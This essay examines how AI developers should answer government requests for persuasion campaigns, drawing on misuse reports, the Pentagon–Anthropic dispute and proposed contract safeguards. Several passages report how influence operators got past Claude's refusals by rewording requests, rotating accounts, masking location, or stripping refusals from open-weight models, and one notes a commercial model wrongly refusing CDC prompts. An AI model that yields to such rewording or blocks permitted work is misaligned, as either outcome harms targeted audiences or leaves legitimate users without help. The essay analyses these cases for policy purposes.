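Models don't always follow their developers' rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the models the company sells "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Training can lag behind a change to the rules, accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, or miss situations that come up only once millions of people use a model. OpenAI has released a set of tests that cover as many of the rules as possible, and reports that its newer models comply better than its older ones. But the tests use only a few examples for each rule, so they can't show how often a model would write targeted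 political messages for a customer who described the job as market research.

Anthropic gives a more practical picture in its September 2026 report on misuse, which covers nine influence operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Claude refused some requests, and the users often found another way to ask:

- The Russian-speaking user in Bangui wanted to name real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the story to anonymous sources instead.
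- The same user had Claude score radio staff partly on their politics. When Claude pointed this out, the user gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.
- Claude recognised one of the Malaysian platform's dossiers as political defamation and balked at language that evoked a psychological operation. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept building.
- Someone producing Russian state media content told Claude to drop its warnings that claims were unverified and present them as confirmed.

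In each case, the user kept much the same aim but described the request differently. A refusal can prevent a particular document from being written, which matters a great deal to anyone it might have named as a militant, but it does less to stop an organisation that has time to experiment. Some requests also look harmless on their own. For example, a Kenyan operator used the same template to produce fake grassroots posts about electricity prices and to promote shops.

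Banning an account works better than refusing a request, because it stops all of the account's requests rather than one. Anthropic banned the accounts it found behind these operations and shared information with other companies and researchers. It can sometimes act before a campaign has an audience, since it sees the planning. But it doesn't always find operations on its own. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner tipped it off about the Central African radio station, and a tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan posts.

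Anthropic's rules on surveillance can also stop audience analysis before anyone writes a message. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account being used to build a platform for studying social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform sorted them into six groups, such as clerical, military and young people, estimated their political leanings, and recommended counternarratives in briefings that looked like government reports. The account also had more than 255 invented social media identities. Anthropic links the account to a commercial intelligence company and found no sign that anyone had used the platform's later stages against real people.

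Bans have limits too. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and the Iranian users got past Anthropic's block on their country with foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. Users can also move to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to someone whose activity OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

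OpenAI has kept finding new operations. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes four covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably run from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. These reports show that the companies enforce their rules against states and people working for them, but nobody outside the companies knows how many operations they missed.

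They also reveal little about approved government customers. The nine operations in Anthropic's report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and many of the users hid who they were. An agency with a negotiated contract doesn't need to hide from the developer, and its contract may permit what would get another customer banned. The developer may also see less of the agency's work. OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive settings its view of what customers do "may appropriately be limited", and wants government oversight officials to check their use instead. This works only if those officials object to influence operations that their own government may have ordered.

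### Models that anyone can download

All of this enforcement depends on the customer using the developer's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Its developer may attach a licence that forbids deception, but can't see what people do with the model, change its behaviour or take it back. Users can also train it further to remove its refusals.

A case from the 2024 American presidential campaign shows how simple it can be to switch models. The start-up Delphi used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that imitated the candidate Dean Phillips for a political group supporting him. OpenAI banned Delphi from its platform. The group then reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

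A government has more money and engineers than a campaign group, and it may prefer to run its own model anyway to keep its records away from a foreign company. The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that doing so would not necessarily make its messages much less persuasive.

Usage policies still make manipulation harder for such a government. If it wants the strongest commercial models, it has to accept their developers' terms or hide what it is doing and risk losing access partway through a campaign. If it runs its own model, it has to find the staff and equipment without help from a developer's engineers, but no AI company will be checking the logs for manipulative uses such as texting anxious mothers late at night.

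## How should a developer answer a government's request?

When a government negotiates its own contract, the developer's published rules determine only part of what the government may do with a model. Someone at the company still has to answer particular requests, and many people think a company should not judge an elected government's requests at all. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about surveillance and weapons, but the arguments on both sides also apply to persuasion.

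### Should a company judge a government?

On 24 February 2026, three days before the government blacklisted Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's executives. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he called their concerns "understandable" but said his department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

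The courts have disagreed about what the government did next. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the blacklisting under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Under either ruling, the department may buy its AI elsewhere, but neither ruling forces a company to sell a service it objects to.

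#### The authority of elected governments

The Washington Times (2026) argues that elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters for the use of force. The companies that supplied radar, jet engines and GPS never had a veto over how the military used those technologies.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, argues that even an innocuous condition gives a company power over policy. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses his example, "you cannot target innocent civilians". Somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. A ban on manipulation is even more open to this objection because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. A company that enforces such a ban is choosing between philosophers' theories for everyone the government addresses.

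Wiblin replies that democracy lets elected leaders make decisions about national security, but doesn't oblige private people to supply whatever those leaders ask for. A speechwriter who turns down a minister, for example, isn't taking over the minister's authority. This is a good reply as long as the company speaks only for itself. Wiblin also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants, but a poll doesn't give a company a mandate. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* objects that representing the American people is the job of public institutions, not Anthropic, but a developer can refuse a request without claiming to represent anyone.

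The argument from a government's authority is also weaker for some kinds of persuasion. That authority comes from voters' judgement, so a government can't justify manipulating that judgement simply by appealing to its authority. Foreign audiences never gave it any authority. But on most domestic questions, such as which disease to vaccinate against first, an elected ministry has a right to decide and an AI company doesn't.

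#### The fear of a private veto

A developer's refusal is a veto only if it stops the government from doing something, so the more easily a government can replace a supplier, the less of a veto that supplier has. People who defend deferring to governments often say both that refusal gives companies a veto and that another supplier will step in, but the second claim weakens the first.

Still, only a few companies make the strongest models, so a rule they all adopted would work rather like a law nobody had voted for. A government may also find it hard to switch once it depends on a model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the military kept using Claude despite President Trump's ban because its classified systems relied too heavily on the model for it to be removed. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government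 users, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation already under way.

Some refusals are mistakes. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a ministry facing a measles outbreak might not be able to wait for a fix.

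These are good reasons for a developer to keep its limits few and specific, and to agree on them before a government depends on the model, but they don't justify having no limits.

#### Will someone else do it?

*Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) points out that OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. The best models perform about equally well, and the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so a developer's refusal may achieve very little.

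Still, a printer who knowingly forges a letter is complicit even if the shop next door would have done it, because he knew what the letter was for and did the work. A developer whose model writes the "Eastside Mothers" text is in much the same position if the developer knows about the campaign. The developer is much less complicit if the ministry only used the model to translate its annual report.

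The replacement may also be worse or slower, or its supplier may set limits of its own. But a ministry that turns to an open-weight model may keep no logs and consult nobody, which could leave its audience worse off. That risk is a strong reason to offer conditional help with a legitimate campaign that needs better safeguards, but a poor reason to help with one that depends on deception, because the safeguards that would make it acceptable would also stop it from working.

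Sanders and Schneier would rather have limits set by law than by companies competing to look ethical. They are right, because a new chief executive can drop a company's principles. But the law has large gaps, particularly for messages to foreign audiences, and a developer has to answer requests before legislators fill them.

#### Audiences who can't object

The most important argument against deferring to the government is that people can't complain about messages they never see. When a campaign is targeted, the developer may be the only outsider who can see all the versions.

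A developer can't always see how a government uses its model. The district court found that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Defense Department used Claude and no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. The policy was "a purely contractual limit". A developer in that position can't claim to be monitoring the government's use on the audience's behalf unless it negotiates a way to do so.

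Weak checks on a government are another reason not to defer to it, but developers would struggle to rank the world's governments fairly. They could more easily judge each campaign by asking whether a court could stop it and whether a newspaper could safely print its messages. A secret campaign by an established democracy may fail this test, while a leaflet about boiling water from a much less democratic government may pass.

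A reasonable compromise is for a developer to defer to an elected government on most lawful aims but decide for itself which methods of persuasion to supply. The developer should defer less when the government is trying to influence how its own voters judge it, or to influence people abroad who have no say in what it does.

### Six questions to ask

A press officer who wants a shorter sentence shouldn't have to fill in a form. For a whole campaign, or any system that sends messages automatically, the developer should ask:

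1. **Who is the audience?** Citizens can vote the government out, but foreigners, children and many migrants can't. The less an audience can do about a bad campaign, the more outside checking it needs.
2. **Is the aim politically contested?** If someone could accept the facts and the government's basic values and still oppose the policy, the government should make its case in public, in one version for everyone.
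3. **Will recipients know who is behind the message?** If not, the developer should refuse unless the concealment protects the recipients themselves, as when a women's refuge disguises a text.
4. **What data will the government use, and how did it get them?** Andrić and Kasirzadeh say that for consent to be informed, people need to know how their data will and won't be used, understand what they are agreeing to, have a free choice and get fair treatment. Records that people had to hand over rarely meet this standard, so the government should use them only for closely related purposes, such as reminding a parent about a missed dose.
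5. **Did it choose these people because of a vulnerability?** The developer can ask whether the ministry would still write to them if they were no easier to influence than anyone else. New parents would still get vaccine reminders, because their babies need vaccines. Bereaved parents chosen because grief makes them compliant would not.
6. **Who can inspect every variant?** It should be someone outside the office that ordered the campaign. If there is nobody, the developer can still help with a single public text, but not with a system that writes thousands of private ones.

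The developer should refuse if the answers show either deceptive concealment or choosing people for their weakness, even if the rest are good. Good data handling, for example, doesn't make up for a hidden source. Other bad answers usually call for conditions, and the developer should refuse if the government won't accept the conditions.

The government supplies most of the answers and may lie, so the developer should put them in the contract to make a false answer a breach.

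### Six requests

Each request below comes from a government body with no special exemption from the developer's rules.

| Request | Contested aim? | Source shown? | Personal data | Chosen for a vulnerability? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language vaccine leaflets | No | Yes | None | No | Help |
| Research into why parents refuse | No | Yes | Survey answers | No, but the findings could be used that way | Help on conditions |
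| Messages aimed at anxious new mothers | No | Yes | Health records or chats | Yes | Refuse as asked, offer an alternative |
| Praise of a policy before an election | Yes | Yes | Tax or benefit records | No | Refuse, offer a neutral explanation |
| Warnings to migrants | Partly | Yes | Language and location | Possibly | Help on conditions |
| Covert campaign abroad | Usually | No | Varies | Often | Refuse |

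#### Plain-language vaccine leaflets

The developer should help. The main danger is a mistake, so someone medically qualified should check the leaflet and each translation before they go out.

People may reasonably disagree about how many rare side effects a one-page vaccine leaflet should include. Listing every side effect could frighten parents out of proportion to the risk, but leaving out a serious one could look like a cover-up. The leaflet can describe the common and the most serious effects and refer parents to the full list. Excluding unvaccinated children from school is a contested policy, so if the ministry also wants to argue for it, that argument belongs in a separate document.

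A chatbot linked from the leaflet needs more care, because parents will ask about their own children. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review individual medical advice before the patient gets it, and the patient must know that AI helped produce it. The chatbot can explain what the vaccine contains, but if a parent asks about a particular child's allergy, it should pass the question to a nurse.

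#### Research into why parents refuse

A ministry can't answer parents' objections without knowing what they are, so the developer should help. But the ministry could also use the findings to choose which fears to exploit. The developer should ask for voluntary participation, a clear statement of how the ministry will use the answers, and results that describe groups instead of naming people. Removing names may not be enough. If only four families in a village belong to a particular church, people could identify those families from a finding about that church, so the ministry should merge very small groups.

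Refusing all research into distrust of the state would stop parents from telling the ministry what it did wrong. Some people would still refuse it, because they expect the state to use the findings to overcome justified resistance. A better safeguard is to publish the findings, so that community groups can use them too, and to judge any later request for campaign messages separately from the survey.

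#### Messages aimed at anxious new mothers

Suppose the ministry wants to use its health records to find anxious mothers and send them the messages most likely to make them book an appointment. The developer should refuse, because the ministry has chosen these mothers for being easier to pressure. The developer can instead offer to help write a message to all new parents that answers common worries and gives a number to call.

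The answer changes if a maternity service wants to offer the same women treatment for anxiety. The service would write to them even if they were hard to persuade, because they need the treatment. The developer can help if a midwife has asked each mother whether she wants to hear from the service, and the service doesn't reuse the list for vaccination or anything else.

Some people would still object to any list of anxious mothers, since it could leak or a later government could misuse it. Others would say acting on this fear would leave ill women without help. A service could reduce the risk by offering information to every new mother and letting those who want more come forward, though the most unwell may be the least likely to do so.

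#### Praise of a policy before an election

A government that wants tailored messages praising its tax cut a month before an election is asking for help with its re-election at public expense. The developer should refuse, but it can help write one public explanation of the policy that includes the cost and who loses out. This should preferably be released after the election, unless people need the information sooner.

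Opposition parties will be attacking the tax cut all month, as a minister might fairly point out. The governing party can reply with its own money, under the same rules the developer applies to every other party. The developer should also announce in advance when its stricter election rules will take effect, which could be the start of the official campaign. If it picks the date after seeing the request, the losing side will suspect favouritism.

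If the policy is a new law on AI companies, the developer has its own interests at stake and shouldn't be the only judge of whether the government's message is too political. An outside reviewer should decide.

#### Warnings to migrants

If a government asks for help warning people that tonight's sea is too rough for small boats, the developer should help at once, because the warning could save lives. The developer should set conditions before helping with a months-long campaign to deter people from crossing, because the campaign's audience can't vote and the government sending the messages may later detain them.

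The messages should name the government, give accurate risks, and mention any legal route and how to call for rescue. The government can choose recipients by language and place, but not by signs that they are lonely or far from their families. A refugee lawyer independent of the government should read every version, because a threat of detention that is true for one group may be false for another. If a chatbot advises someone on an asylum claim, Anthropic's rule for individual advice again requires a person qualified in that field to review what it says.

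Some people would refuse even under these conditions, arguing that a government that has closed the safe routes is using a danger it helped create, and that the developer would be helping to keep people from asylum. Others would say that an accurate warning helps someone on a beach in Calais, whatever that person thinks of British policy. Either view is defensible, but a developer that agrees to help should insist that the campaign inform people who may have a right to protection as well as discourage those who don't.

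#### A covert campaign abroad

The developer should refuse a campaign like the secret posts against the Sinovac vaccine. None of the usual conditions would make it acceptable. A public archive, for example, would reveal the source and end the campaign.

An army might reply that its rivals already run covert campaigns. The developer can help the army detect those campaigns and publish signed rebuttals, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. The developer shouldn't expect to moderate a covert campaign by taking part, because if it can't see how a military customer uses the model, it won't know when the campaign has gone too far.

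Two exceptions are harder to dismiss. One is misleading enemy soldiers about a raid, which is a question about the laws of war more than about public persuasion. The other is sending accurate news to people living under censorship, who could be imprisoned for reading something openly linked to a foreign government. The sender can often disguise the file from the police but name itself inside, so readers know who sent it. If even that would endanger them, people will disagree about what to do, and a sales team should not make the decision.

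A developer has to make this refusal explicit in its contracts. In its talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but insisted on keeping two, neither of which was about persuasion.

### Conditions that can work

#### A public archive

The archive should contain every version of a message, in every language, with its dates, the number of recipients and the rule for choosing them. The government should add each version on the day it goes out, because an archive that appears after an election can't help voters. A chatbot has no fixed messages, so the government can publish the chatbot's instructions and some of its conversations, with the users' permission and without their names.

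An archive can expose people. If an entry reads "Sent to two households on Mill Lane with a child who missed a dose", neighbours can work out whose child it was. The contract should set a minimum size for the groups the archive describes, or have an independent inspector hold the details of smaller groups.

#### Logs

The archive contains the messages people received, but not the government's reasons for sending them. Logs should include the instructions to the model, the rejected drafts, the test results and the reason the software chose each message. An inspector could then see if officials had rejected an honest draft because a frightening one got more bookings.

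The developer shouldn't necessarily hold these logs, since they may contain citizens' private conversations. An independent custodian could store them, or the ministry could store them in a form it can't alter, but somebody outside the ministry must be able to read them. In Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, a safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't intervene. That may suit classified work, but it doesn't help an audience unless another independent person checks the scores.

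#### Outside audit

The auditor should choose which messages to examine, because a ministry choosing its own sample will tend to pick good ones. Comparing messages sent to similar families is particularly useful. If two mothers have the same missing dose but only the anxious one got a frightening text, the auditor can ask why. Auditors should also be able to interview recipients and publish their findings, and neither the ministry nor the developer should be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome report. Where a public oversight body already has these powers, the developer doesn't need to set up a separate auditor.

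#### A right to stop service

American procurement rules mostly protect the government. In October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, introduced a contract clause for language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time and gives the supplier seven days to report any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails. The clause also overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer selling under the clause therefore shouldn't assume that its usage policy will protect anyone, and should try to negotiate its limits on persuasion into the contract.

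Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel, known as Project Nimbus, goes further. It prevents the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or halting it because of boycott pressure, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). In April, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) described American rules, then still in development, that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A developer that accepts such terms can't stop working on a campaign it objects to.

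Governments reasonably fear losing a service they rely on. The contract can address this by letting the developer pause one campaign while flood warnings and clinic bookings continue. The developer should give its reasons in writing, and the ministry should be able to appeal quickly to an outside reviewer. Both sides should also test a switch to another supplier early on, so that stopping is a real option. Stopping doesn't undo messages already sent, so the contract should require the government to correct any that were false.

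### What can the model judge by itself?

According to OpenAI's account of its Model Spec, a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely has information about the user's intent, what happens to its answer afterwards or what safeguards exist elsewhere. It can still recognise an invented mother, a false statistic or a made-up deadline, and it can refuse an official who asks outright for a text that exploits a parent's anxiety. But it can't tell whether the parents consented to the use of their data, whether another office is sending them a contradictory message, or whether the ministry will remove its own name before sending the message.

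Models also do harm if they respond to this uncertainty with constant suspicion. In OpenAI's example, a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business. Likewise, a model should help with an ordinary public notice without demanding proof of good intentions. When a missing fact would change the answer, it can ask a short question, such as whether the message will carry the ministry's name. The model can't check an official's claim that an ethics board has approved the campaign, so that claim shouldn't count for much if the text would be cruel even with approval.

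Developers shouldn't assume that a model's government version will always refuse what its public version refuses. The constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* points out that this constitution doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department.

The contract has to cover the things that span many conversations: the source of the data, the rule for choosing recipients, the archive, the logs and the right to stop. If the developer can monitor use, software can enforce some of these terms, for example by blocking any message that isn't in the archive. Otherwise the developer depends on auditors.

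Human reviewers should check cases in which both the facts and the values are in dispute, such as campaigns near an election or warnings to migrants. They need to see the whole campaign, because a letter that looks harmless alone may be one of a hundred that contradict each other. They also need to check again after launch if software keeps rewriting the messages. Nobody can read a million texts, so a ministry that wants a person to approve each version may have to limit itself to 50.

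Suppose an official asks for a late-evening text to mothers identified as anxious in the ministry's records. The model can decline to exploit their anxiety and offer a calm reminder for all parents instead. If the official accepts the reminder but sends it only to the anxious mothers at eleven at night, the model won't detect this. The logs would record the timing and the recipient list, and an auditor could compare them with the archive. The developer could then pause the campaign while keeping the clinic's booking service running.
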